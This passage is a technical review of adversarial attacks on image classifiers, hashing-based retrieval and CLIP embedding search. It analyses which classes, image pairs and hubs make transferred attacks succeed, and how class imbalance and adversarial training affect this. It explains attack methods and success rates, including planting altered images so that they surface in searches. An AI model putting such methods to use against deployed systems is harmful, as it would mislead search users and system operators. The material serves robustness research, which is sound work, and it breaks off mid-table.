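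Similarity between classes can produce such a link, because models confuse classes that look alike. When Sun and colleagues retrained their model without the four weak classes (bird, cat, deer and dog), the worst remaining class had an error of 49.3% under attack, compared with 81.2% for the worst class in the full dataset. When they removed car, frog, ship and truck instead, the worst error hardly changed, at 80.5%. We would expect this if the model mostly confused the weak classes with each other and with the remaining animals.

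A model's bias towards one class has the opposite effect. If a model with only two classes, cat and dog, shifts its boundary to label more images "cat", it recognises more cats but also mislabels more dogs as cats. This could explain why the models of Medi and colleagues mislabelled so many images as cats, even though cat was not among the three classes they recognised worst.

Backgrounds can also lead a model to mistake one class for another more often than the reverse. Sun and colleagues show a bird that their ordinary adversarially trained model misclassified. Its outstretched wings and blue background make it resemble the training images of planes. Many planes have such a background, but a plane in the sky need not look like a typical bird photograph. If such errors are common, they would help explain why models often mistake other images for planes, even though they usually recognise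 planes better than average under attack.

Sun and colleagues tried to correct for both source and destination classes during training. For the source classes, their method stops each attack near the decision boundary, using the last altered image that the model gets right and the first that it gets wrong. For the destination classes, it makes the model's probabilities for these images more equal. Worst-class error under attack was 81.2% with ordinary adversarial training, 73.9% with the first correction alone and 70.3% with both. But equal probabilities also weaken PGD, so the further 3.6-point drop in error doesn't prove that a biased choice of destination causes the weakness.

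On CIFAR-10, the classes whose images are often misclassified only partly overlap with the classes that images are often mistaken for. Cat is often in both groups. Many deer images are misclassified but few other images are mistaken for deer, and plane shows the opposite pattern. All of this evidence comes from white-box attacks or unattacked images.

In the transferred attacks tested by Inkawhich and colleagues, monkey images were the easiest to get misclassified as snakes, but the attack got other images misclassified as monkeys only 13.7% of the time. Clothing was hard in both directions. The attack succeeded 32% of the time in getting clothing misclassified as snakes and 8.9% of the time in getting other images misclassified as clothing. The low figure for monkeys may only mean that weasels are a poor proxy for them. A fair test would need surrogates trained on the same classes as the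 victims, and attacks from every class towards every other.

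## Minority classes in two-class image tasks

A two-class task has only one wrong answer, so untargeted and targeted attacks are the same. Every misclassified image from one class is assigned to the other. If the attacker uses equal numbers of images from each class, the class that loses more images therefore receives fewer, whereas in CIFAR-10 cat often both loses and receives many. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) uses two-class tasks to study uneven transfer caused by a difference in the number of training images per class. This cause cannot operate in CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common.

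### Three tasks and eight combinations

An attacker usually doesn't know how the victim model was trained. The acronym DUMB stands for three things the attacker may get wrong: the dataset source, the model architecture and the balance between the classes.

The tasks were to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers built one dataset from Bing image searches and another from Google. After they had removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, each dataset had 5,000 images per class, of which 3,500 were for training and 1,000 for testing. They then deleted training images of one class at random to get four levels of balance:

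| Balance | Minority class | Majority class |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 40/60 | 2,334 | 3,500 |
| 30/70 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 20/80 | 875 | 3,500 |

Bicycles, cats and men were always the minority classes, but the test sets stayed balanced. With three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11), each task had 24 models, and each model served as a surrogate against all 24, including itself. The last column below, calculated from the design, shows how many of the 24 surrogates fall into each case for any one victim.

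| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Balance | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 1 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 3 |
| C3 | same | different | same | 2 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 6 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 1 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 3 |
| C7 | different | different | same | 2 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 6 |

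C1 is a white-box attack, and the other seven cases involve transfer. Alecci and colleagues ran seven attacks: FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random step, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Square (which uses a model's output probabilities instead of its gradient) and TIFGSM, which is designed to transfer better by working on slightly shifted copies of the image. They also tried six simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. They ran 12,960 tests in total.

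For most attacks, the researchers chose the perturbation limit that fooled the surrogate most often, up to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is nearly five times the usual 16/255. The only restriction was that the perturbed images had to have an average structural similarity of at least 0.4 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

Attacks transferred poorly between architectures. TIFGSM was usually the strongest, and on images of men and women it succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight cases. Images of bicycles and motorbikes, which the models classified almost perfectly, were the hardest to attack. The simple edits did better than one of the seven attacks in 101 of 336 comparisons on men and women, mostly where the architectures differed.

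### Men mistaken for women

The results by class are for TIFGSM on the men-and-women task. When the victim's training set was 20% men and 80% women, attacks on photographs of men worked whatever the balance of the surrogate's training set. These attacks became harder as the victim's training set approached equal numbers of men and women. Victims trained on the 20/80 split hardly ever mistook an altered photograph of a woman for one of a man.

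Men were always the minority, so the 20/80 result alone could reflect something about photographs of men. The trend across the four levels is better evidence because the training set changes while the attacked class stays the same. A second set of models with women as the minority would have settled the question. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, since each set of adversarial examples had 150 images per class, and the standard deviation of a single rate is therefore at most about 4 percentage points.

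Some of the successes may not be due to the attack. The researchers attacked only images that "the model" had classified correctly, and "the model" seems to mean the surrogate. If so, an image of a man that the victim model already classified as a woman would count as a success. But even if the least accurate model made all its errors on images of men, it would still classify more than half of those images correctly, so these errors cannot explain why the attack worked so consistently.

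The difference between classes also probably varies across pairs of models. Where TIFGSM fooled the victim on nearly every image, it must have had high success rates on both classes. Most of the difference presumably comes from pairs with different architectures, where the attack succeeded less often.

Alecci and colleagues also compared how much perturbation each class needed in a white-box test on the attacker's own surrogate model. In the cats-and-dogs task at 20/80, a small change was enough for cats, the minority, while dogs needed a larger one. The main tests used one strength for both classes, so an altered cat would typically end up farther beyond the surrogate's decision boundary than an altered dog and have a better chance of crossing the victim's boundary too.

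### A boundary that moves towards the rarer class

A model with one feature shows how unequal numbers can produce such a difference. Suppose the feature follows a normal distribution in each class, with standard deviation σ, and the centre of the majority class lies a distance D above that of the minority class. If π_min and π_maj are the shares of the two classes in the training data, the boundary that minimises the average training error lies at a distance

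$$t = \frac{D}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{maj}}}{\pi_{\text{min}}}$$

from the centre of the minority class. With equal shares the logarithm is zero and the boundary lies halfway. When the majority is larger, an image near the halfway point more probably belongs to it, so the classifier makes fewer errors by giving it more of the disputed ground.

Take D = 3 and σ = 1. At 20/80 the boundary moves from 1.5 to 1.04. If an attacker can shift the feature by 1 in either direction, the two classes fare as follows on test images:

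| | Either class, 50/50 | Minority, 20/80 | Majority, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre to boundary | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.96 |
| Error without an attack | 6.7% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Attack success on correctly classified images | 25.9% | 39.4% | 14.7% |

The minority class is now 2.7 times as vulnerable as the majority, although the two classes have the same shape and the attacker has the same budget for both.

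*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on where the victim's boundaries lie relative to the original and altered images. The example above has only one feature, so every surrogate pushes a minority image in the same direction. An attack that always uses its whole budget therefore succeeds at the rates given earlier, regardless of the surrogate's class balance. This matches the finding that attacks on images of men from every kind of surrogate worked against 20/80 victims.

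The surrogate's class balance matters if the attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate is balanced, with its boundary at 1.5, and the victim is 20/80, with its boundary at 1.04. A minority image moved up just past 1.5 is also well past 1.04, so it transfers. A majority image moved down to just below 1.5 is still above 1.04, so it fails. If the two models swap roles, the minority image stops just past 1.04 and fails, while the majority image transfers. A mismatch in balance can therefore help an attack on one class and make it fail on the other, which fits the researchers' warning that such mismatches can severely reduce transfer.

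### How well the explanation fits

Alecci and colleagues did not test this explanation, since they measured neither the distance from each class to the boundary nor the accuracy on each class before the attack. Three of their results are consistent with it: attacks on the minority class succeed more often, they need less perturbation, and the advantage shrinks as the victim's classes become equal in size.

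The accuracy on clean images gives a rough check. The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect model. For men and women they were:

| Architecture | Bing, 50/50 | Bing, 20/80 | Google, 50/50 | Google, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| VGG-11 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In the one-feature example, the average error on a balanced test set rises by 2 points, from 6.7% to 8.7%. The two Google-trained models that start from about the same accuracy lose 4 and 5 points. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the 20/80 models were trained on only 875 photographs of men, a quarter as many as the balanced models. A network trained on few photographs of men may recognise men poorly even if the boundary is in the right place for what it has learned. Deleting images changes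 both the class ratio and the amount of data, so the study can't separate the two effects. Models trained on 875 images of each class would show how much of the drop comes from the shortage alone.

The formula also implies that imbalance matters less when the classes are easy to tell apart. With D = 6 instead of 3, the boundary moves only 0.23 out of a distance of 3. The clean scores loosely follow this pattern, falling by 3 to 5 points for men and women but by no more than 3 points on the other two tasks. So the reported class rates come from the task where the effect should be largest, and the difference for bicycles and motorbikes may be much smaller.

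Stronger class imbalance is also associated with more transfer outside image recognition. *FENCE* (2019), a study of attacks on security classifiers, made adversarial examples on a neural network and tested them on two other kinds of model. At a class ratio of 1, 40% transferred to logistic regression and 51.7% to a random forest (a collection of decision trees). At a ratio of 50, the figures were 98.2% and 94.8%. The paper attributes the increase to weaker models being easier to attack. That explanation is compatible with a shifted boundary but does not require one.

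### Adversarial training under the same mismatches

Adversarial training could make the minority class worse off. Training against a budget of ε acts as if the centres were closer together, as in the two-class theory of Xu and colleagues. In the one-feature example, D − 2ε therefore replaces D in the second term of the formula, and the boundary shifts farther. With ε = 0.5, it moves from 1.04 to 0.81. The attack with a budget of 1 then succeeds on 46.4% of correctly classified minority images, up from 39.4%, and on 10.4% of majority images, down from 14.7%. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) similarly proves that, for a linear classifier with many features, standard adversarial training widens the gap between a majority and a minority class.

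The same paper shows that giving the two classes different budgets can adjust the gap. If the training attack in the example moves minority images by 1 and leaves majority images unchanged, the boundary is at 1.31 instead of 0.81.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on the same three tasks. They trained 240 victim networks per task, using ordinary training and nine alternatives for each of the 24 earlier configurations. In most of the nine, a fifth of the training images had been altered in advance. Three used only noise or simple edits, so they were not adversarial training in the usual sense. Only the "adaptive" strategy, which attacks the network as it learns and gradually raises the attack budget, comes close to the method of Mądry and colleagues.

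They scored each defence by its mitigation rate, the proportion by which it lowers an attack's success rate:

$$\mathrm{AMR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adv}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

The mitigation rate is the relative drop in attack success rate (ASR) from the ordinary model to the defended one. If a defence cuts ASR from 50% to 20%, the mitigation rate is 60%. If ASR rises from 4% to 6%, the rate is −50%.

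The adaptive strategy was the best against strong attacks, with a mitigation rate of up to 96.69% on bicycles and motorbikes. But 20.53% of all assessments had a negative rate, meaning the defended model was easier to fool than the ordinary one. Most of these failures were against weak attacks, with 72.53% involving attacks that had succeeded at most 20% of the time without the defense. In such cases, a few more misclassified images can produce a large negative percentage. Attacks that had succeeded more than 60% of the time accounted for less than 3% of the failures, and the average loss in those was 5% or less.

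Marchiori and colleagues highlight C4 and C8, which had the most failures. Those cases also contain the most pairs of models. The last column below divides each case's share of the failures by its share of the pairs, so 1 is the average:

| Case | Differences between surrogate and victim | Share of pairs | Share of failures | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | none | 4.2% | 1.61% | 0.39 |
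| C2 | balance | 12.5% | 7.45% | 0.60 |
| C3 | architecture | 8.3% | 10.84% | 1.30 |
| C4 | architecture, balance | 25.0% | 32.00% | 1.28 |
| C5 | dataset | 4.2% | 2.17% | 0.52 |
| C6 | dataset, balance | 12.5% | 7.44% | 0.60 |
| C7 | dataset, architecture | 8.3% | 9.79% | 1.17 |
| C8 | dataset, architecture, balance | 25.0% | 28.70% | 1.15 |

Failures were about twice as frequent when the architectures differed. When they did, a different class balance had almost no effect (1.30 against 1.28, and 1.17 against 1.15). Attacks transferred poorly between architectures, so many of these failures were probably the small changes in low success rates described above.

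The main results combine the two classes, so they do not show whether adversarial training protects the minority class. In the one-feature example, adversarial training raises the average success rate only from 27.0% to 28.4%, but it widens the gap between the classes from 25 points to 36.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) later extended this work to detectors that classify images of faces as real or fake. It kept the classes balanced and varied only the dataset and the architecture. The results show that a defence can fail on unfamiliar images even when neither class is rare. Training on PGD examples from several surrogates cut the average success of attacks transferred between different detectors from 68.7% to 14.4% on images from the dataset used for training. On images from another dataset, it cut success only from 55.8% to 54.1%, and training on FGSM examples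 raised it to 66.0%.

### Imbalance made by deleting images

In the DUMB experiments, the rare class was a random sample of a common one, so it was smaller but just as varied. Real minority classes often differ in other ways. Their images may be unusually uniform, which could make them easy to recognise despite having few examples, or they may be a mixture of unrelated things. The datasets were also small, and the models started from pretrained networks, which may need fewer examples of a class than networks trained from scratch.

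It also matters that the test sets are balanced. If 80% of the images a model classifies in use are of women, the shifted boundary in the one-feature example gives the best average accuracy. Moving it back to the middle would protect men better but cause more errors overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In malware detection, for example, the rare class is the one an attacker most wants to disguise.

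Alecci and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to tasks with many classes. In those tasks, a rare class has several neighbours, each with its own frequency, so the boundary could move towards the rare class on one side and away from it on another. An attack might cause few errors in a rare class that resembles no other, but many in a common class that lies between two more common ones. *TAET Two Stage Adversarial Equalization Training on Long Tailed Distributions* (2025) addresses training sets with a few large classes and many small ones. Its method starts with ordinary training and then switches to adversarial training, and the paper also proposes a "balanced robustness" score for such data. A transfer study could also use unbalanced training sets, removing images from one CIFAR-10 class at a time, retraining the surrogate and the victim, and testing whether cars become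 as vulnerable as cats when they are rare.

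## Vulnerable pairs in hash-based image retrieval

A classifier always gives an answer from its list of classes, even when no class fits the image well. An image search engine returns pictures that resemble the submitted one, so an altered image may resemble nothing in the collection. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang (2021) studied how well targeted attacks on such engines transfer to an unseen model. Most attacks failed, but they succeeded far more often for certain combinations of an image and a target, which Xiao and Wang call vulnerable pairs. They compare these pairs to the susceptible classes that Pan and colleagues looked for in classifiers.

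### Searching with codes

Deep hashing speeds up searches of large image collections. A network turns each image into a short string of bits, its hash code, and is trained to give similar images similar codes. Researchers usually replace the last layer of a classification network with a hash layer, which has one output per bit. Positive outputs become +1 and negative outputs −1. The search engine stores the codes of all its images in advance, so each search only requires computing the query image's code.

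The engine compares codes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. For codes of K bits, this is

$$D(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(K - h(x_i)\cdot h(x_j)\right)$$

Here h(x) is the code of image x, and the dot product multiplies two codes bit by bit and adds up the results. Take two 8-bit codes:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
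| First image | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second image | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The codes agree on six bits and differ on two, so the dot product is 6 − 2 = 4 and the distance is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Real codes usually have 16 to 64 bits. In Xiao and Wang's experiments, a search returned every image whose code differed in at most 5 bits from the code of the query, the image the user submits.

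Since the distance is the same in both directions, an attacker can alter either the query or an image in the collection. Xiao and Wang are mainly concerned with the second, because search engines gather pictures from the web automatically. An advertiser could put a picture online after altering it so that its code lies near those of running shoes. Anyone who later searched with a photograph of running shoes might see the advertisement.

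### Why many attacked images retrieve nothing

An untargeted attack on a hashing network only has to move the image's code more than 5 bits away from the codes of similar images, and almost any direction will do. A targeted attack has to bring the code within 5 bits of the target's. With 64-bit codes, the number of codes that close to a given one is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{64}{i} = 8{,}303{,}633$$

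There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible codes. Even if a collection contained 100,000 different codes, a random code would have less than a one in 20 million chance of lying within 5 bits of any of them.

Although the code of an attacked image is not random, it often falls in this empty space on the victim model. The perturbation moves the image away from its own class without bringing it close enough to the target, so the search returns nothing. A classifier would still give such an image the label with the highest score, which might be the attacker's target by a small margin.

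In a preliminary test on ImageNet, Xiao and Wang made targeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-152 and tried them on a ResNet-50. About 10% transferred between ordinary classifiers, but less than 1% transferred between hashing networks. Xiao and Wang warn that this low average should not reassure search engine operators, because an attacker who chooses the target well can succeed much more often.

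### Pairs that start close together

A pair consists of an image x and a target image x_t. Xiao and Wang call it vulnerable if the two codes differ by more than 5 and at most 18 bits on the surrogate:

$$5 < D_{\text{surrogate}}(x, x_t) \le 18$$

They call pairs that are farther apart "normal" and discard pairs already within the retrieval threshold. An attacker can find the vulnerable pairs without access to the victim, since the definition uses only the surrogate's codes.

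Xiao and Wang trained six networks (ResNet-34, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNeXt-101, SE-ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories with HashNet, a common hashing method. They paired each of 500 source images from the test set with one target image from each category, which made 50,000 pairs. From these they sampled equal numbers of vulnerable and normal pairs. The attacks ran for 32 steps with a large perturbation budget of 32/255. An attack counted as successful if a search with the altered image returned at least 10 images from the target's category, whether or not the target image was among them.

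Each network served as the surrogate for the other five, giving 30 combinations of surrogate and victim. The table shows the average success rates. The averages for normal pairs, and both averages for FGSM, are calculated from the paper's results for the individual combinations.

| Attack | Vulnerable pairs | Normal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.6% | 0.03% |
| Feature-level attack | 9.22% | 0.18% |
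| PGD | 11.05% | 0.52% |
| PGD-like attack with varied inputs | 11.33% | 0.55% |
| The same with momentum | 11.61% | 0.87% |
| Xiao and Wang's noise-tolerant attack | 16.85% | 1.82% |

The noise-tolerant attack searches for a perturbation that keeps the image within 5 bits of the target on the surrogate even with random noise added. It tries several noise levels and selects the altered image that tolerates the most noise.

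On average, PGD transferred 21 times as often for vulnerable pairs as for normal ones, and the noise-tolerant attack nine times as often. The rates varied widely between models. PGD succeeded on 30.0% of vulnerable pairs when transferred from DenseNet-161 to ResNet-152, but on only 1.5% from ResNet-101 to SE-ResNet-50. In 14 of the 30 model combinations, it never succeeded on a normal pair. But vulnerable pairs had higher transfer rates than normal ones in all 30 combinations and with all six attacks, so the difference does not depend on a few unusual models.

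Although a distant target is very hard to reach on an unseen model, the starting distance hardly mattered on the surrogate itself. PGD succeeded there on 98.7% of vulnerable pairs and 96.1% of normal ones. This is further evidence, at least with such a large budget, against the "forbidden distance" that Pan and colleagues proposed as a limit on what an attack can reach.

A simple calculation shows why distance can affect transfer so strongly. Suppose an image and its target are 12 bits apart on the victim model, and the attack corrects each differing bit independently with a probability of 0.4. To reduce the distance to 5 or less, it has to correct at least 7 bits, which happens about 16% of the time. If the two start 25 bits apart, it has to correct at least 20, and the chance falls to about 0.005%. Real bits are not independent, because one change to a picture can flip several at once,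 so the real effect should be less extreme.

The attack still failed on most vulnerable pairs. Afterward, the altered images from these pairs were on average about 16 bits from their targets on the victim model, compared with about 25 bits for normal pairs. The average vulnerable pair was therefore still about 11 bits outside the retrieval threshold. Most pairs that transferred successfully had started between 10 and 20 bits apart on the surrogate, but so had many of the pairs that failed.

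### How much of the success comes from the attack

Some vulnerable pairs may have matched on the victim without any attack. Xiao and Wang removed pairs that were already close enough to match, but they appear to have checked only on the surrogate. A pair that is 8 bits apart on the surrogate might be 4 bits apart on the victim, so the victim could return images from the target's category for the unaltered photograph. Classification studies can have the same problem, but it is probably worse here because the researchers chose the vulnerable pairs for their similarity, and the networks' retrieval accuracies were only 64.2% to 77.5%.

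The FGSM results point to such a problem. When DenseNet-161 was the surrogate, FGSM succeeded on 7.9% of vulnerable pairs on DenseNet-161 itself and on an average of 8.3% on the five other networks, although an attack should work better on the model it was designed for. Unequal filtering would explain this result, because the selection excluded pairs that were already similar under DenseNet-161 but not pairs that were already similar under the victim networks.

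However, clean errors cannot explain the whole effect. The noise-tolerant attack succeeded on vulnerable pairs more than twice as often as FGSM, and because both attacks were tested on the same pairs, the difference must come from the perturbations. To measure how much each attack adds, researchers would also have to search with the unaltered images and subtract those successes.

### Why a vulnerable pair is not a vulnerable class

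The comparison with susceptible classes is partly right. Pan and colleagues also tried to predict an attack's outcome from distances, but unlike Xiao and Wang, they did not test on models the attacker had not seen. If there are not too many errors on clean images, Xiao and Wang's results are good evidence that distance on a surrogate predicts which targeted attacks will transfer.

But the result concerns pairs of images, selected because they were close together. It shows that nearby targets are easier to reach, which could be true even if every class were equally vulnerable. The success rates are averages over all sampled pairs, and they do not rank the categories. Here are two invented arrangements of six classes, each with three pairs of classes that have similar codes:

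| Arrangement | Similar classes | Similar neighbours of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Separate couples | fox–wolf, dog–cat, bus–truck | 1 for every class |
| One central class | fox–wolf, fox–dog, fox–cat | fox 3; wolf, dog and cat 1; bus and truck 0 |

If attacks transfer only between similar classes, the average success rate over all pairs of classes could be the same in both arrangements, even though only the second has a class that stands out.

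Hamming distance cannot show whether foxes are the easiest class to disguise or the easiest to imitate. The distance from fox to wolf is the same as from wolf to fox, so it predicts that attacks will succeed equally in both directions. But a class can have one weakness without the other, as deer do in CIFAR-10.

Xiao and Wang's sample would also be too small to rank classes. With 500 source images, each category has about five. Each category has only one target image, so a category might look hard to reach just because its target image is unusual.

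Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, show how much the choice of target image matters. An attack that aims at a single cat photograph does badly if that photograph lies far from the other cats, since a search around its code returns few of them. They therefore aim at an "anchor code", which they find by taking several images of the target class and letting them vote on each bit. Suppose three cat images have these 4-bit codes:

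| Image | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second cat | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third cat | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Anchor code | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The anchor code differs from each cat's code by 1 bit, for a total distance of 3. The first cat's code differs from each of the other two by 2 bits, for a total of 4. Bai and colleagues prove that no code has a smaller total distance than the one the vote produces.

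Targeted mean average precision (t-MAP) measures an attack's success and is high when images with the target label appear near the top of the search results. In a white-box test on ImageNet with 48-bit codes, attacks aimed at one random image of the target class scored 62.5%, and attacks aimed at the vote of nine images scored 82.3%. The choice of target image alone changed the score by about 20 points, which could easily hide a difference between classes or be mistaken for one.

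A study of vulnerable classes would therefore need many source images and several target images, or anchor codes, per category. It could then separate the effect of the class from that of distance with a model such as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + a_s + b_t - \gamma D$$

where P is the probability that the attack transfers and D is the starting distance on the surrogate. The number a_s measures how easily images of source class s reach their targets, b_t measures how easy target class t is to reach, γ is the effect of distance and μ sets the average level. If every a_s and b_t were close to zero, a class would be vulnerable only because it had many near neighbours. Counting the vulnerable pairs that involve each category would then be enough to find the vulnerable classes.

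One reason to expect some differences in b_t is that a successful attack has to retrieve 10 images of the target category, which is easier when many of that category's codes lie close together. If the category's images are scattered over several distant clusters, the attack would have fewer places to aim for. Like Gao and colleagues' theory about dense regions, this predicts that compact classes are easier to imitate on an unseen model.

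### Whether closeness carries over between models

Vulnerable pairs can help an attacker only if images with similar codes on the surrogate tend to have similar codes on the victim. The two models do not have to give each image the same code. If the victim's codes were the surrogate's with the third bit flipped, every image would have a different code on each model, but the distances between images would be the same.

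In *Once and for All*, Tang, Ye and colleagues found even closer agreement in face recognition. When they plotted the codes that four hashing networks gave to the same collection of faces, the clusters looked similar, and the centre of the whole collection had almost the same code on every network. They argue that an attack should therefore transfer if it moves an image away from the original centres or towards a target's centre.

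Some of this agreement may come from the training method. All four networks were trained with CSQ, which constructs a set of well-separated codes and trains the network to place each class around one of them. If the networks received the same codes for the same people, their class centres would agree even if the networks had little else in common. Xiao and Wang used HashNet, which instead learns its codes from pairs of similar and dissimilar images, so the plots are weak evidence about their models.

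CSQ can also help test where vulnerable pairs come from. It takes its class centres from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their entries. With 64-bit codes, the centres of any two classes that use these rows are 32 bits apart, even for similar classes such as wolf and fox. If every image had exactly the code of its class, no two images from different classes would be within 18 bits of each other, so there would be no vulnerable pairs. Any vulnerable pairs found in practice would involve images that the network had placed far from their class centre, which would be a sign of fragile images more than of similar classes.

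Researchers could train HashNet and CSQ networks on the same categories and attack the same images. If the attacks still turned wolves into foxes more easily than into buses on the CSQ networks, the similarity between the animals would matter for transfer even when their class codes were no closer together than those of other classes.

### Later attacks on hashing networks

Later attacks transfer much better. In *DiffHash*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a written description of the target image to guide a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 hashing network and tested them on five others. The t-MAP on these five networks was between 61.1% and 67.3%, compared with 6.7% to 8.7% for unaltered images. Bai and colleagues' attack reached only 10.6% to 12.2% on the same networks.

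These figures are not comparable with the 16.85% for vulnerable pairs. To compute t-MAP, researchers rank the whole collection by distance and examine the top of the list, so a search always returns something. An altered image 15 bits from its target could score well if everything else were farther away, but under Xiao and Wang's threshold it would retrieve nothing.

*DiffHash* averages its results over all target labels, and ranking the labels by t-MAP could be misleading. Many photographs carry several labels, so even an unaltered image often retrieves pictures with the target label. In a test on HashNet networks, unaltered images already had a t-MAP of 62.0% on NUS-WIDE (21 labels), and the attack raised this only to 64.2%. On MS-COCO (80 labels), it raised the t-MAP from 24.1% to 53.4%. The attack had a far larger effect on MS-COCO, even though the final score was higher on NUS-WIDE.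 A label that appears in many photographs would likewise look easy to target even if the attack did nothing. A fair comparison would subtract each label's score for unaltered images.

Other studies also report averages for whole datasets, and some test transfer between code lengths, which is easier than transfer between architectures. In *HUANG*, Huang and Shen (2025) made examples for 16-bit codes on MS-COCO. These had a t-MAP of 52.3% on the 16-bit network and 48.2% on a 64-bit network that used the same hashing method. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) reports a similar result for different code lengths, but when its examples were transferred from AlexNet to VGG-11, they raised t-MAP by only 8.84 points above the level for unaltered images.

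Research on faces comes closer to what a class-level study needs, because each person is a class with many photographs. Tang and colleagues created a single perturbation that a user could add to any photograph to stop a search from finding other pictures of the same person. They made it on a ResNet-34 and tested it on a ResNet-50, where mean average precision, a measure of how well the search finds the right person, fell from 91.1% to 29.6%. The collection had about 440 photographs of each of 28 people, enough to compare them individually, but the published figures are averages over everyone. In *Three-in-One*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2024) later made such perturbations more resistant to the image compression that social networks apply.

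*AdvHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the attack whose design best fits the question. It produces a small patch that makes any image with one chosen label retrieve images with another, so the results can be tabulated by source and target class. But the patches hardly transfer. When Tang and colleagues adapted them to faces, patches made on the ResNet-34 lowered mean average precision on that network from 91.1% to 8.6%, but on the ResNet-50 only from 91.1% to 89.2%.

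## Hubs in embedding-based image retrieval

Many newer search engines store an embedding of each image instead of a hash code. An embedding is a vector of the network's outputs, usually several hundred numbers long. The engine compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them and returns the k images most similar to the query. It sets no distance limit, so a search always returns results.

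Models such as CLIP place images and texts in the same space, so people can search for pictures by typing a description. Some pictures turn up in far more searches than others, whether or not they fit the description. Researchers call the extreme cases hubs, and an attacker can make one on purpose.

### The k-occurrence count

The k-occurrence of an item x is the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours:

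$$N_k(x) = \sum_{q} \mathbf{1}\left(x \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } q\right)$$

A hub is an item whose count is far above the average. Take five points in a plane: H at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), B at (0, 2), C at (−2, 0) and D at (0, −2). With k = 1, the counts are:

| Point | Its nearest neighbour | Distance | N₁ of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | A | 1 | 4 |
| A | H | 1 | 1 |
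| B | H | 2 | 0 |
| C | H | 2 | 0 |
| D | H | 2 | 0 |

Each point has one nearest neighbour, so the counts add up to 5 and average 1. H is the hub, and B, C and D are antihubs, the term *GICDM* (2026) uses for points that appear in no other point's list. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) measures hubness by the skewness of the counts. Skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetric around their average, and it is about 1.3 here.

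In a plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. This limit rises steeply with the number of dimensions, which leaves room for much larger hubs. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) treated hubness as part of the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulties that come with high-dimensional data. *GICDM* finds that hubness increases with the number of dimensions even in normally distributed data.

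In a search engine, an image's count is the number of queries that return it. *TowerBridge* (2026) examined 21 CLIP models and treated roughly the 5% of images with the highest counts as hubs. When a text search returned a wrong image, that image was a hub 28.1% of the time on the median model and 41.2% of the time on one of OpenAI's original models. So even without an attack, hubs account for several times their share of the errors.

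### Why a central item attracts so many queries

Let q₁ to qₙ be the embeddings of n queries, scaled to length 1, and q̄ their average. The average similarity between these queries and an item with embedding v is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v, q_i) = \lVert \bar q \rVert \,\cos(v, \bar q)$$

An item that points in the same direction as the average query therefore has the highest possible average similarity, ‖q̄‖. An item halfway between two queries has a similarity of 0.87 with both if they are 60° apart, but only 0.5 if they are 120° apart. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) derive the same optimum in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*.

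A hub can have a high average similarity to a group of queries and still not rank first for all of them, because the correct picture for a query may be even closer to it. Whether the hub ranks first across the group depends on how tightly the queries cluster and how well the competing pictures match them.

### One altered image and 25,000 descriptions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered ordinary images, within a budget of 16/255, so that their embeddings were close, on average, to those of a sample of queries. They tested these adversarial hubs on MS COCO, using 5,000 photographs as the collection and their 25,000 human-written captions as the queries. The table gives the share of captions for which each image ranked first. The figures are averages over 100 hubs, each made from a randomly chosen photograph and added to the collection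 on its own.

| Model | Right image first, no hub | Right image first, hub added | Hub first | Standard deviation between hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
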